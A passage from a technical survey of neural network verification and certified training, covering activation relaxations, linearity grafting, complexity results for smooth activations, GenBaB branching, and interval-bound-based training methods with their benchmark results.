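| ReLU | 1.00 | 0 | 16.0 |
| Leaky ReLU, slope 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 15.8 |
| Parametric ReLU, slope 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 8.0 |
| GELU | 0.68 | 0.15 | 16.0 |
| tanh | 0.22 | 0.16 | 6.6 |
| Sigmoid | 0.018 | 0.014 | 1.6 |

ReLU has the loosest fit on [−1, 1] before any splitting. One split removes all of its error but only about a quarter of tanh's, so ReLU suits complete verifiers better than its first-column figure suggests.

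The areas for the sigmoid are small partly because of its scale. Since tanh(x) = 2·sigmoid(2x) − 1, a designer can turn any tanh network into a sigmoid network that computes the same function by rescaling the weights and biases. The pre-activations then cover twice the range, and the apparent advantage disappears.

### Training the slopes

Henriksen, Leofante and Lomuscio (2022) replace ordinary ReLUs with parametric ones in *Verification-friendly Networks*. They also add a penalty to the training loss. According to their research group, SAIL (2023), this penalty pushes neurons towards the smallest error in the linear relaxation that verifiers commonly use. By the identity above, training can reduce this error by moving a slope towards 1. It can also shift the neuron's input range away from zero, as stability training does. If every slope reached 1, the network would become a linear function,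 which is trivial to verify but a poor classifier. Training therefore has to balance the penalty against the ordinary loss.

Verification overhead reportedly fell by an order of magnitude, with 30 to 100% fewer timeouts and no loss of accuracy. Combining the penalty with adversarial training improved certified robustness by up to 36% over adversarially trained ReLU networks. These results come from one toolkit based on symbolic interval propagation, which carries bounds through the network as linear expressions, much as CROWN does. A penalty on relaxation error should help such a tool most. The study doesn't establish whether trainable slopes add anything to a network already trained on bounds, because in 2023 the group still planned to study the relation to certified training next.

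Complete verifiers need little adaptation for these networks, because a parametric ReLU still has two straight pieces that meet at zero. Duong and colleagues note that VeriStable's method of detecting stable neurons works equally well for leaky and parametric ReLUs.

Another trainable activation, ParamRamp, rises from zero and levels off again beyond a trainable point. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2021) combines it with certified training. In almost all settings, these networks had lower error than ReLU networks on clean images, under attack and in verification. The gain required careful initialisation of the trainable points, and some networks overfitted.

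### Linearity grafting

A parametric ReLU can become nearly linear during training. *Linearity Grafting* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) instead selects neurons in a trained network and replaces each of their ReLUs with a straight line, ax + b. A verifier then has only one case to check for each of these neurons, and unlike neurons pruned to zero, they still pass information on.

They start from an adversarially trained network and rank its neurons twice. The instability score r_u depends on the number of images for which α,β-CROWN finds the neuron unstable. The significance score r_s depends on the size of the gradient at the neuron's output, a rough measure of how much the network relies on it. The method grafts the neurons with the highest values of

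γ·r_u − r_s,

and reduces γ from 2 to 0 as it goes. To graft 20% of the neurons, for example, it selects 5% with γ = 2, then 5% each with γ = 1.5, 1 and 0. Early choices thus favour unstable neurons, and later ones favour neurons the network can spare. Another 100 epochs of training adjust a and b for each grafted neuron, together with all the network's weights. The slopes mostly settle between 0.1 and 0.3, and the intercepts near 0.

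Chen and colleagues then ran α,β-CROWN for up to 300 seconds per image on the first 1,000 test images. The table shows the effect of grafting half the neurons, at ε = 0.1 for MNIST and 2/255 for the others. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

| Network | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 7 layers | 99.3% → 98.7% | 97.1% → 92.7% | 0.1% → 82.3% |
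| SVHN, 7 layers | 89.7% → 78.8% | 75.7% → 63.9% | 16.7% → 57.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers | 80.0% → 74.1% | 62.2% → 58.8% | 37.4% → 50.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 11-layer residual | 76.7% → 60.1% | 60.1% → 46.1% | 0.8% → 38.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | 84.9% → 62.2% | 68.1% → 47.7% | 1.3% → 39.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 17 million parameters | 90.7% → 62.6% | 73.6% → 49.4% | none → 28.3% |

On MNIST, grafting reduced the share of unstable neurons from 31% to 6% and raised certified accuracy by 82 points, while standard accuracy fell by only 0.6 points. On CIFAR-10, the larger networks lost 16 to 28 points. The largest had so many unstable neurons that the verifier ran out of its 48 GB of memory both before grafting and with 30% of the neurons grafted.

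It is unclear whether the grafted networks are more robust. The seven-layer CIFAR-10 network was robust on somewhere between 1% and 68% of images before grafting, and on between about 39% and 48% afterwards. Grafting makes it possible to prove robustness on many more images, but attacks also succeed more often.

The choice of neurons matters more than the trainable line. In the four-layer CIFAR-10 network, grafting random neurons gave a certified accuracy of 42.5%. Choosing them by score but replacing them with zero gave 48.4%, and adding trainable lines gave 50.4%. Changing the weights of the two scores, significance and instability, largely trades standard accuracy for certified accuracy. In the seven-layer network, selecting only by low significance gave 82.4% standard accuracy and 2.1% certified accuracy, while selecting only by instability gave 59.4% and 38.7%. Weighting the two scores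 equally gave 77.9% and 14.5%.

Grafting can also be combined with the techniques of Xiao and colleagues. Adding the stability penalty, l1 regularisation and pruning of small weights raised the four-layer network's standard accuracy from 74.1% to 76.2%, and its certified accuracy reached 52.6%.

Chen and colleagues present grafting as a faster alternative to certified training. Their four-layer network took 1.13 hours to train, against 16.26 hours with one certified training method, and its standard accuracy was 16 points higher and its certified accuracy almost 3 points higher. Certified training has since improved a great deal. At the same radius, the narrower of the two certified CIFAR-10 networks that Ladner and colleagues describe beats the grafted network by more than nine points on both kinds of accuracy, although its verifier was allowed more than three times as long per image.

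### What exactness costs with smooth activations

The activation function also determines how hard verification is in the worst case. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) covers the simplest cases, including networks in which every activation is the identity. Such a network is a linear function, so verifying it reduces to a modest number of linear programs. The problem is therefore in P, meaning that an algorithm can solve it in time that grows only polynomially with its size.

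With piecewise linear activations, deciding whether a counterexample exists is in NP, which means that every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. Wurm's certificate lists the linear piece that each neuron is on and the output condition that fails, and a linear program then confirms that some input fits this description. The argument covers plain, leaky and parametric ReLUs as well as grafted networks, so replacing plain ReLUs with any of these alternatives keeps the problem in NP.

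Squaring breaks the argument. A network with the activation x² can express the condition x² = 2, whose solutions are irrational, so nobody can write them down as fractions. It can also multiply two values, because

xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2,

and with sums and products it can express any system of polynomial equations. Deciding whether such a system has a solution in real numbers is the defining problem of a class called the existential theory of the reals, or ∃ℝ. Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021), in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete*, describe ∃ℝ as a counterpart of NP in which the certificate may contain real numbers and the checking machine can calculate with them exactly. Every problem in NP is also in ∃ℝ, and Wurm calls the gap between the two "presumably large".

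Wurm proved that exact verification is ∃ℝ-complete for every non-linear polynomial activation, meaning that it is in the class ∃ℝ and is at least as hard as anything else in it. For several other activations he proved only that verification is ∃ℝ-hard, so it may fall outside the class. These include the exponential, the Gaussian, arctan and ELU, which returns positive inputs unchanged and maps a negative x to eˣ − 1.

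Nobody knows whether an algorithm can exactly verify networks that use sigmoid or tanh. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) studies networks that may combine ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic variant of ReLU. It proves that there is an algorithm that always verifies these networks correctly if and only if there is one that decides whether statements about real numbers with addition, multiplication and the exponential function are true. Alfred Tarski asked whether the second algorithm exists, and the question has been open since the 1950s.

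All these results concern exact answers. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, allow a small tolerance δ. The verifier must answer "yes" if some input brings the output within δ of the forbidden region and "no" if every output stays more than 2δ away, and it may give either answer in between. This version is NP-complete for tanh, sigmoid, GELU, ELU, arctan and most other activations in use, even for very narrow networks. The tolerance matters because a counterexample with irrational coordinates can be rounded to a nearby point with finitely many digits, and a bound on how fast the function can change guarantees that the output there is almost the same.

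Practical verification already involves tolerances like this. In the 2026 competition, a counterexample earned full points if its computed output missed the stated condition by no more than 0.0001, but Ladner and colleagues did not let such a counterexample overturn another tool's proof.

Choosing piecewise-linear activations helps only when the weights are fixed and the inputs vary. Some verification problems involve changes to the weights, for instance through a fault. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) shows that such problems can be ∃ℝ-hard even for ReLU networks, because multiplying an unknown weight by an unknown activation already gives a polynomial.

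### Branch and bound for general non-linearities

If a property holds with some margin, a verifier can in principle prove it for a smooth network without exact arithmetic on the activation curves. Each split shortens the intervals and brings the bounding lines closer to the curve, until the remaining error is smaller than the margin. Whether this is practical depends on how many splits it takes.

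GenBaB, the method of Shi and colleagues, chooses its splits so that fewer are needed. A ReLU has only one sensible splitting point, zero, but for a sine or GELU neuron the best point depends on the bounds on its input. Before verification starts, GenBaB takes many possible pairs of input bounds, finds the splitting point for each that leaves the smallest total area between the upper and lower linear bounds on the two sides, and stores it in a table. This is done once per network and takes between 49 seconds for sigmoid and 112 seconds for sine. To decide which neuron to split, GenBaB estimates how much each candidate would improve the final bound, reusing linear bounds saved from the first pass.

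Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 1/255. They removed the images that plain CROWN could prove and those that were successfully attacked, then allowed 300 seconds for each of the remaining 100. The table shows how many of these were proved on networks labelled as four layers of 100 neurons. "Simple branching" always splits at the interval's midpoint and chooses neurons by a rule adapted from ReLU networks.

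| Activation | No branching | Simple branching | GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 28 | 34 | 58 |
| tanh | 25 | 34 | 49 |
| Sine | 4 | 9 | 60 |
| GELU | 44 | 64 | 82 |

The counts cover only difficult queries, so they don't measure certified accuracy on all images. They also don't rank the activations, because each network has its own set of queries. They do show that a poorly chosen split loses much of the benefit of branching, most clearly for sine. Larger networks are still hard to verify. With 500 neurons per layer, GenBaB proved 24 queries for sigmoid, 22 for sine and 39 for GELU.

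On MNIST, GenBaB's results varied by network. For a convolutional sigmoid network, it proved 92 of 100 images robust, and attacks showed that at most 97 could be. For a nine-layer tanh network, it proved only 59 of a possible 96. Branching helped little or not at all on some networks, and for two of these, Shi and colleagues suspect that training without regard to robustness had left the initial bounds too loose. They also found that another group's published result for a sigmoid network could not be fully valid, because it counted 96 of the 100 images as proved robust even though attacks had found counterexamples for eight.

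Even networks in the class whose verification problem is complete for ∃ℝ can be verified when they are small. *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks* (2022) applies branch and bound to networks whose outputs are polynomials of their inputs. For the shallowest network at the smallest perturbation radius, it reached 88.0% certified accuracy, compared with 77.4% for a ReLU verifier on a standard ReLU benchmark. For deeper networks or larger radii, it proved robustness for far fewer inputs than attacks failed to break.

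GenBaB is now part of α,β-CROWN. One of its earlier tests used a network for electricity grids that takes power demand as input and outputs a plan for the power plants. The properties to prove are physical constraints on that plan, so the verifier must handle sines, sigmoids, squares and products in the same query. GenBaB proved 22 of the 23 queries, and an attack found a counterexample to the other. Without branching, the verifier proved 16.

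## Training on interval bounds

Sparse weights, stability penalties and grafting all tighten a verifier's bounds indirectly. Certified training puts the bounds in the loss, so that gradient descent optimizes the quantity the verifier will later compute. Most current methods use interval bound propagation, although it is the loosest of the common relaxations. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) showed that intervals are enough if the training is set up carefully, although earlier results had suggested that training needed tighter bounds, which take more computation.

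### From intervals to a loss

Instead of the two ends of each interval, the method keeps a centre μ and a radius r. An image x with perturbation radius ε starts with μ = x and r = ε in every coordinate. A linear layer turns these into

μ′ = Wμ + b, r′ = |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The intervals are the same as in ordinary IBP, but this form needs two matrix multiplications instead of four. At a ReLU the method goes back to the two ends, μ − r and μ + r. Bounding the outputs costs about as much as running the network twice.

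The next step is to build the worst-case logits (logits are the class scores that the last layer outputs). The correct class y gets its lower bound, and every other class gets its upper bound. The usual classification loss, cross-entropy, equals

log(1 + Σ exp(f_j − f_y)), summed over the wrong classes j,

so it grows whenever a wrong class gains on the correct one. Computed from the worst-case logits, it is at least as large as the loss at any input in the region, including inputs that no attack would find.

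In a small example, a network has inputs 0.6 and 0.4 with ε = 0.1, and its first layer computes 2x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + 3x₂. The centres are 0.8 and 1.8 and the radii are 0.3 and 0.4, which gives the intervals [0.5, 1.1] and [1.4, 2.2]. Both intervals are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged, and their outputs are z₁ and z₂. The correct class scores 3z₁ + z₂ and the only other class scores z₁ + z₂. If the scores are bounded separately, the correct class could fall to 2.9 and the other could rise to 3.3, for a loss of log(1 + e^0.4) ≈ 0.91. But the difference between the scores is 2z₁, which is never below 1. Gowal and colleagues therefore merge the last layer with the subtraction before they compute the bound, which lowers the loss here to log(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.31, compared with 0.18 on the unperturbed input.

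Training minimises a mixture of the ordinary loss and the worst-case one:

L = κ · (loss on the clean logits) + (1 − κ) · (loss on the worst-case logits).

The coefficient κ starts at 1 and falls slowly to ½. Because r′ depends on the absolute values of the network's weights, the second term resembles l1 regularisation, except that it penalises each weight according to how much it widens the final bounds.

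Interval bounds are very loose for an ordinary network, but this training changes the network so that the bounds become fairly tight. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, certified accuracy rose to 91.95% from the 80.68% that Xiao and colleagues had reached with stability training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it rose from 21.78% to 32.04%. The group also trained a network on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. Its certified accuracy at 1/255 was only 6.13%, though a classifier that always gives the same answer would get 0.1%.

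*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports, based on information from Gowal and colleagues, that the CIFAR-10 result required an extra adversarial loss as well as interval bounds. Without that loss, certified accuracy was about 27%.

### Keeping the bounds from exploding

Training at the full radius from the first step tends to diverge or produce a useless network. Gowal and colleagues found they had to start at a radius of ε = 0 and raise it slowly. Later work stretched this warm-up to as many as 900 of 2,000 epochs (passes through the training data). *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) traced the need for this warm-up to two problems.

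One is the choice of initial weights. Suppose each neuron in a layer has n inputs, with weights drawn independently from a distribution that is symmetric around zero. The linear layer multiplies the average interval width by n·E|w|, where E|w| is the average absolute weight, and the ReLU then halves it. From layer to layer the width therefore changes by a factor of

(n/2) · E|w|.

Standard initialisation schemes keep the size of the activations steady but don't control the width of the intervals. Under the widely used Xavier scheme, a layer with n inputs widens the intervals by a factor of √n/4, which is 45 for a fully connected layer with 32,768 inputs. Shi and colleagues instead draw the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n, which makes the average absolute weight 2/n and the factor exactly 1.

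The other problem is that interval training switches neurons off. A ReLU that is inactive on the whole region outputs an interval of width zero, so interval training, unlike the stability penalty, favours inactive neurons over active ones. With a short warm-up, so many neurons switch off that the network can no longer classify well.

Batch normalisation reduces this bias. It shifts and rescales each neuron's pre-activations to a fixed mean and variance over the current batch of images, which moves the bounds back towards zero. Shi and colleagues use it in every layer and compute the mean and variance from unperturbed images. They also add a warm-up regulariser, with one term that penalises widening bounds and another that penalises an imbalance between active and inactive neurons. The regulariser's weight is proportional to 1 − ε/ε_target, so it falls to zero when ε reaches its final value,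 ε_target.

With these changes, networks reached a certified accuracy of 34.97% on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 8/255 after 160 epochs, and the total computation needed for training fell by a factor of 20 to 60. Later interval-based methods all build on these changes. However, batch normalisation is easy to implement incorrectly. Mao and colleagues found published code in which the mean and variance changed between the attack and the loss within a single training step, and code that computed them from only part of a batch. Their library, CTBench, sets them once per batch.

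### Why looser bounds train better networks

If training minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss, a tighter bound ought to give a better network. Zhang, Chen and colleagues applied this idea in CROWN-IBP, which computes intervals for the hidden layers and CROWN's linear bounds for the output. During warm-up, the method can shift gradually from the linear bounds to plain intervals, so that the tighter bounds stabilise early training. In their experiments, CROWN-IBP beat the earlier interval methods on both standard and certified accuracy.

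But networks trained with tighter relaxations throughout training are usually worse than those trained with intervals. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) attributes this to the shape of the loss. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps and relies on the loss changing smoothly, which it does not do under some tight relaxations.

For an unstable ReLU, CROWN chooses a lower line of slope 1 if the interval reaches further above zero than below, and of slope 0 otherwise. With bounds of −1 and 1.01, the lower line is z ≥ h, which allows the output to be as low as −1. With bounds of −1.01 and 1, the line is z ≥ 0. A tiny change in the weights can therefore move the neuron's lower bound by a whole unit, and the gradient doesn't reflect this jump. On a normally trained MNIST network, Jovanović and colleagues found the most discontinuities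 of this kind for CROWN, some for a variant of CROWN-IBP and for a third relaxation, hBox, and none for intervals.

DeepZ, a relaxation that encloses each ReLU between two parallel lines, also trains poorly, even though it is continuous and fairly tight. In the measurements, its bounds reacted very strongly to small changes in the weights from early in training, which makes each gradient a poor guide to the next step.

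A later attempt smooths the loss instead of loosening the bounds. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) replaces the loss at the current weights with its average over weights perturbed by random Gaussian noise. An average over a jump is a slope, so the discontinuities disappear. The paper tests two ways of following the smoothed loss. Policy Gradients with Parameter-based Exploration works even for relaxations that have no usable gradient, while Randomized Gradient Smoothing scales better to larger networks. Both improved training with tight relaxations, which supports the explanation by Jovanović and colleagues. They haven't displaced intervals, which Mao and colleagues still considered the most effective basis for training in 2025. (Interval training also raises a network's propagation tightness, meaning that the computed boxes come closer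 to the true ranges, and training on other relaxations does not.)

### Three ways to weaken the regularisation

Interval bounds are easy to train on, but they overestimate the worst-case loss, so training lowers accuracy partly to guard against losses that no permitted input can cause. SABR, TAPS and MTL-IBP reduce the estimate by using an adversarial attack. Their losses may fall below the true worst case, so a low training loss no longer proves that the network is robust. The final guarantee still holds because a complete verifier checks the trained network separately.

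The earlier absolute-value network, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) on [−1, 1], shows the differences. Its true maximum is 1, but interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2. For simplicity, we assume the loss equals the output.

**SABR** propagates a small box instead of the whole region. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, first run an attack to find a bad input x′, then place a box of radius τ around it, and compute the interval loss for this box alone. In the notation of *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024),

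L_SABR(x, y, ε, τ) = max L_IBP(x′, y, τ), over all x′ within ε − τ of x.

Restricting x′ keeps the small box inside the original region. In the example with τ = 0.1, the worst centre is 0.9 (or −0.9). For 0.9, the box is [0.8, 1], on which the second neuron is off and the interval bound is exactly 1. Setting τ = ε gives ordinary interval training, and setting τ = 0 gives adversarial training. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR also shrinks the intervals towards zero at every ReLU, which weakens the regularisation further.

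**TAPS** splits the network in two. It propagates intervals through the first part to get a box of possible intermediate values, then attacks the second part by searching this box for the worst values, separately for each class. The intervals overestimate the worst case and the attack underestimates it, so the errors partly cancel. Training both parts together requires a rule, which *TAPS* (2023) calls a gradient connector, for passing gradients from the point the attack finds back to the ends of the box. In the small example, the method gains nothing if the split comes after the ReLUs, because the box there is [0, 1] × [0, 1] and the attack picks the corner (1, 1), which no single x produces. STAPS combines TAPS with SABR by starting from SABR's small box.

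**MTL-IBP** is the simplest of the three. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, compute the adversarial loss and the interval loss separately and take a weighted average:

L = (1 − α) · L(f(x_adv), y) + α · L_IBP(x, y),

where x_adv is the input found by the attack. In the example, α = 0.1 gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1. The attack yields a lower bound on the worst-case loss and the intervals an upper one, so some α between 0 and 1 would hit the true value exactly, if anyone knew it. A close relative, CC-IBP, averages the logits before applying the loss. Since cross-entropy is convex, the CC-IBP loss is never larger than the MTL-IBP loss for the same α.

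### What CTBench found

Published comparisons of these methods had used different verifiers, schedules and amounts of tuning. In CTBench, Mao and colleagues tuned each method and used it to train the same seven-layer convolutional network. The table gives standard accuracy followed by certified accuracy.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.27% / – | 91.27% / – | 47.96% / – |
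| Adversarial | 88.67% / ≈ 0 | 78.71% / ≈ 0 | 46.78% / ≈ 0 |
| IBP | 67.49% / 55.99% | 48.51% / 35.28% | 26.77% / 19.82% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60% / 57.11% | 48.25% / 32.59% | 28.44% / 22.14% |
| SABR | 77.86% / 63.61% | 52.71% / 35.34% | 30.58% / 20.96% |
| TAPS | 74.44% / 61.27% | 49.96% / 35.25% | 28.64% / 21.58% |
| STAPS | 77.05% / 64.21% | 51.49% / 35.11% | 30.63% / 22.31% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 54.28% / 35.41% | 35.97% / 27.73% |

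At the small CIFAR-10 radius, interval training (IBP) lowers standard accuracy by 24 points. MTL-IBP halves that loss and certifies eight points more. At the larger radius, MTL-IBP is still almost six points more accurate than plain IBP on clean images, but its certified accuracy is only 0.13 points higher, so the work on weaker regularisation has added almost no certified robustness there. Networks built from distance neurons reach a higher certified accuracy at this radius, 40.39%.

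The zeros for adversarial training were again measured on only ten images each. At 2/255, the adversarially trained network withstood attacks on 72.41% of the images and the MTL-IBP network on 67.69%. Certified training may therefore have made the network slightly less robust in exchange for proofs, unless the attacks missed many counterexamples on the adversarially trained network. On MNIST, the loss in accuracy is small. Plain IBP at ε = 0.1 reached 98.87% standard and 98.26% certified accuracy, while standard training reached 99.50%.

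Treating the methods equally also narrowed the gap between old and new ones. In the original publications, MTL-IBP was 10.4 points ahead of IBP in certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The lead fell to 8.4 points in CTBench because IBP gained more from tuning. Mao and colleagues found that many published settings overfit the training images, and they corrected this mainly with stronger l1 regularisation.

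### Comparing whole frontiers

Each of these methods has a setting that trades standard accuracy for certified accuracy, so a single pair of accuracies is one point on a curve. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) compare the curves in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. They trained 300 networks for each method and dataset, using an optimiser to choose all the settings jointly. They kept a network only if no other network trained with the same method beat it on both measures. To save time, they ranked the candidates with fast incomplete verifiers and ran α,β-CROWN only on the best.

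Older methods improved a great deal. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN-IBP reached 76.33% standard accuracy and 60.94% certified accuracy, which are almost nine and almost four points above its CTBench results. At 8/255 all the methods performed about equally, and each contributed at least one network to the combined frontier. IBP and CROWN-IBP did best where standard accuracy matters more, and SABR and MTL-IBP did best where certified accuracy matters more. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, only SABR and MTL-IBP were on the frontier. SABR's networks had the highest standard accuracy, and MTL-IBP's had the highest certified accuracy.

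These results, like most in the field, come from tuning on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images instead, the frontiers at 2/255 were worse everywhere. Holding those images back from training may have lowered accuracy somewhat, but the researchers conclude that the published figures substantially overstate how well certified training generalises.

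### Learning from a robust teacher

Adversarially trained networks are accurate and withstand attacks, so they may have something to pass on to a network that can be verified. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, first train such a network as a teacher and then train a student of the same design with the loss

L = (1 − α) · KL(P_teacher(x) ‖ P_student(x_adv)) + α · L_IBP(x, y).

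P is the vector of class probabilities, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The student is trained to give the attacked image the same probabilities that the teacher gives the clean image. The method, AD-CERT, is otherwise the same as MTL-IBP.

An ordinary adversarial loss keeps falling as the correct class's logit rises further above the others, so training pushes the logits apart without limit. With soft targets from a teacher, the loss is lowest when the student's logit for class i exceeds its logit for class j by log(P_i/P_j), where P_i and P_j are the teacher's probabilities for those classes. If the teacher gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 5%, the best gap is log 18 ≈ 2.9, and a larger gap increases the loss. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother.

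It is essential that the student copy its teacher on attacked images. In a test at 2/255 without any interval loss, a student that copied its teacher only on clean images withstood attacks on 30.72% of images, compared with 72.41% for the teacher. When the student copied its teacher on attacked images, it reached 73.62%.

The next table compares AD-CERT with networks that Kaulen and colleagues retuned, choosing for each method the point that came closest to its CTBench result or beat it. CC-DIST, an earlier distillation method by De Palma, matches the teacher's internal features instead of its output probabilities.

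| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, retuned | 69.18% / 55.99% | 50.98% / 35.35% | 32.12% / 21.60% |
| CROWN-IBP, retuned | 76.33% / 60.94% | 52.47% / 34.41% | 30.82% / 22.20% |
| SABR, retuned | 80.15% / 64.44% | 56.06% / 34.26% | 42.10% / 27.42% |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | 79.87% / 64.54% | 54.18% / 35.27% | 39.75% / 30.67% |
| CC-DIST | 81.55% / 64.60% | 55.13% / 35.52% | 43.78% / 27.88% |
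| AD-CERT | 79.21% / 65.08% | 53.69% / 35.84% | 40.06% / 28.19% |

Melis and colleagues claim that AD-CERT has the best certified accuracy for ReLU networks in all their settings, but they compared it with the CTBench results. AD-CERT leads the retuned MTL-IBP by about half a point on CIFAR-10 and trails it by 2.5 points on TinyImageNet. Better tuning of an existing loss has thus gained at least as much as AD-CERT's new loss. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the narrower of the two certified networks in the 2026 competition beat both AD-CERT and the retuned MTL-IBP on standard and certified accuracy.

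The comparison between the two distillation methods is also uncertain. When Melis and colleagues trained both in the same setup at 2/255, AD-CERT reached 65.20% certified accuracy and CC-DIST reached 59.80%. De Palma had reported 64.60% for CC-DIST. The shared settings were chosen for AD-CERT, and Melis and colleagues acknowledge that tuning CC-DIST and its teacher could close part of the gap.

### Training time and sensitivity

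If a standard training step takes time T, an interval step takes about 2T. With an attack of M steps, a training step takes (M + 2)T for SABR and MTL-IBP, and AD-CERT adds one run of the teacher. TAPS takes the longest because it attacks once per class. With ten classes, eight attack steps and half of the network's computation in the second part, TAPS takes 46T and SABR takes 10T.

Müller, Eckert and colleagues report that training SABR on one consumer graphics card took about 7 hours for CIFAR-10 and two and a half days for TinyImageNet. Training AD-CERT on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took 7.4 hours on part of an A100 data-centre processor, and verifying the test images took another 72.5 hours. At 8/255, verification took only 10 hours, because bounds that take little compute settle most of the images that any method can settle.

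Tuning multiplies the computation required. For MTL-IBP, Kaulen and colleagues' 300 training runs on H100 processors took 237 hours on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 1,577 hours on TinyImageNet. Verifying the selected CIFAR-10 networks took another 1,300 hours. Cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image reduced that to 208 hours and left the frontier almost unchanged.

The searches are hard to avoid because good settings don't carry over from one task to another. The best α for AD-CERT was 0.005 on TinyImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 it was 0.01 at ε = 2/255 and 0.5 at ε = 8/255. Lowering α on TinyImageNet steadily raised standard accuracy. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but collapsed once the interval term became too weak. Kaulen and colleagues found that other settings matter nearly as much, including the length of the warm-up and whether training uses a larger ε than testing.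 Gradually shifting from the clean to the worst-case loss proved crucial for IBP and CROWN-IBP, although many later studies had dropped this step.

Retraining with another random seed can also change a result by half a point, so Kaulen and colleagues disregard differences smaller than that. Melis and colleagues trained MTL-IBP three times on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and measured a standard deviation of 0.90 points in certified accuracy, about seven times MTL-IBP's lead over plain IBP in CTBench.

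## Width and depth

CTBench compared training methods on a single architecture, a seven-layer convolutional network. In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) studied how a network's width (neurons per layer) and depth (number of layers) affect the accuracy of interval bounds. Their results favour networks that are wide and only moderately deep, which helps explain why the seven-layer design is so common.

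### Propagation tightness

Their measure is propagation tightness, the size of the smallest box that contains the true outputs divided by the size of the box that IBP computes. It is easiest to calculate for a linear network, which has no activation functions and computes f(x) = W_L ⋯ W₂W₁x. If every input can change by at most ε, the two boxes have the radii

true radius: |W_L ⋯ W₂W₁| ε
IBP radius: |W_L| ⋯ |W₂||W₁| ε

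where ε stands for a vector with that value in every coordinate, and the bars replace each entry of a matrix with its absolute value. The true radius allows positive and negative terms to cancel before the absolute value is taken, and the IBP radius doesn't. Dividing the first by the second gives the tightness of each output. At 1, IBP is exact, and near 0 its bounds are useless.

For example, a network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output might have W₁ = (1, −1) as a column and W₂ = (1, 1) as a row. The hidden values are x and −x, so the output is always 0. The product of the matrices is 1 − 1 = 0 and the product of their absolute values is 1 + 1 = 2, so the tightness is 0/2 = 0. IBP gives a bound of 2ε on the output's change in either direction, although the output is constant. With biases of 2 and stable ReLUs, this is the earlier network that always outputs 4 and for which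 intervals gave [3, 5]. If W₂ is (1, −1) instead, the output is 2x, both products equal 2, and the tightness is 1.

IBP can be exact even if a network has negative weights. In a two-layer network, input j reaches output i through every hidden neuron k, and the path through k multiplies it by W₂[i,k]·W₁[k,j]. IBP is exact if and only if, for each pair of i and j, no two of these products have opposite signs, because then the paths' contributions cannot cancel. This condition holds if the weights within each layer share a sign, as non-negative weights do. T4V encourages such layers.

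The condition is still very restrictive. Suppose a network has d inputs, d outputs and no zero weights, and consider any two inputs and any two outputs. Four paths connect them through a given hidden neuron. Multiplying the weights along all four paths uses each of the four weights involved twice, so the result is positive. If IBP is exact, each entry of W₂W₁ has the same sign as the product of the weights along each of its paths, so the four corresponding entries also multiply to a positive number. Any three of their signs then determine the fourth. The signs in one row and one column of W₂W₁ therefore determine all the others, so a designer can freely choose only 2d − 1 of the d² signs, or 19 of 100 when d = 10.

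As a result, any two rows of W₂W₁ have either the same signs in every column or opposite signs in every column. In a linear classifier with three classes, at least two class scores would have to respond in the same direction to a change in any pixel. With more layers, more terms have to agree in sign.

For ReLU networks, Mao and colleagues compute tightness very close to a given input, where no ReLU switches state. They drop the inactive neurons and apply the linear formula to the rest. They checked this approximation against exact values from a MILP solver on a three-layer MNIST network. The error stayed within about 0.5% for radii up to 0.05 and reached 2.2% at 0.1.

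### Tightness before training

Random initial weights make interval bounds very loose. In a two-layer linear network with n hidden neurons and normally distributed weights centred on zero, each entry of W₂W₁ is a sum of n terms with random signs. Most of these cancel, so the typical size of the sum grows like √n, while the sum of the absolute values grows like n. Mao and colleagues derive the ratio of the expected box sizes:

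t(n) = √π · Γ((n + 1)/2) / (n · Γ(n/2)) ≈ √(π/(2n)),

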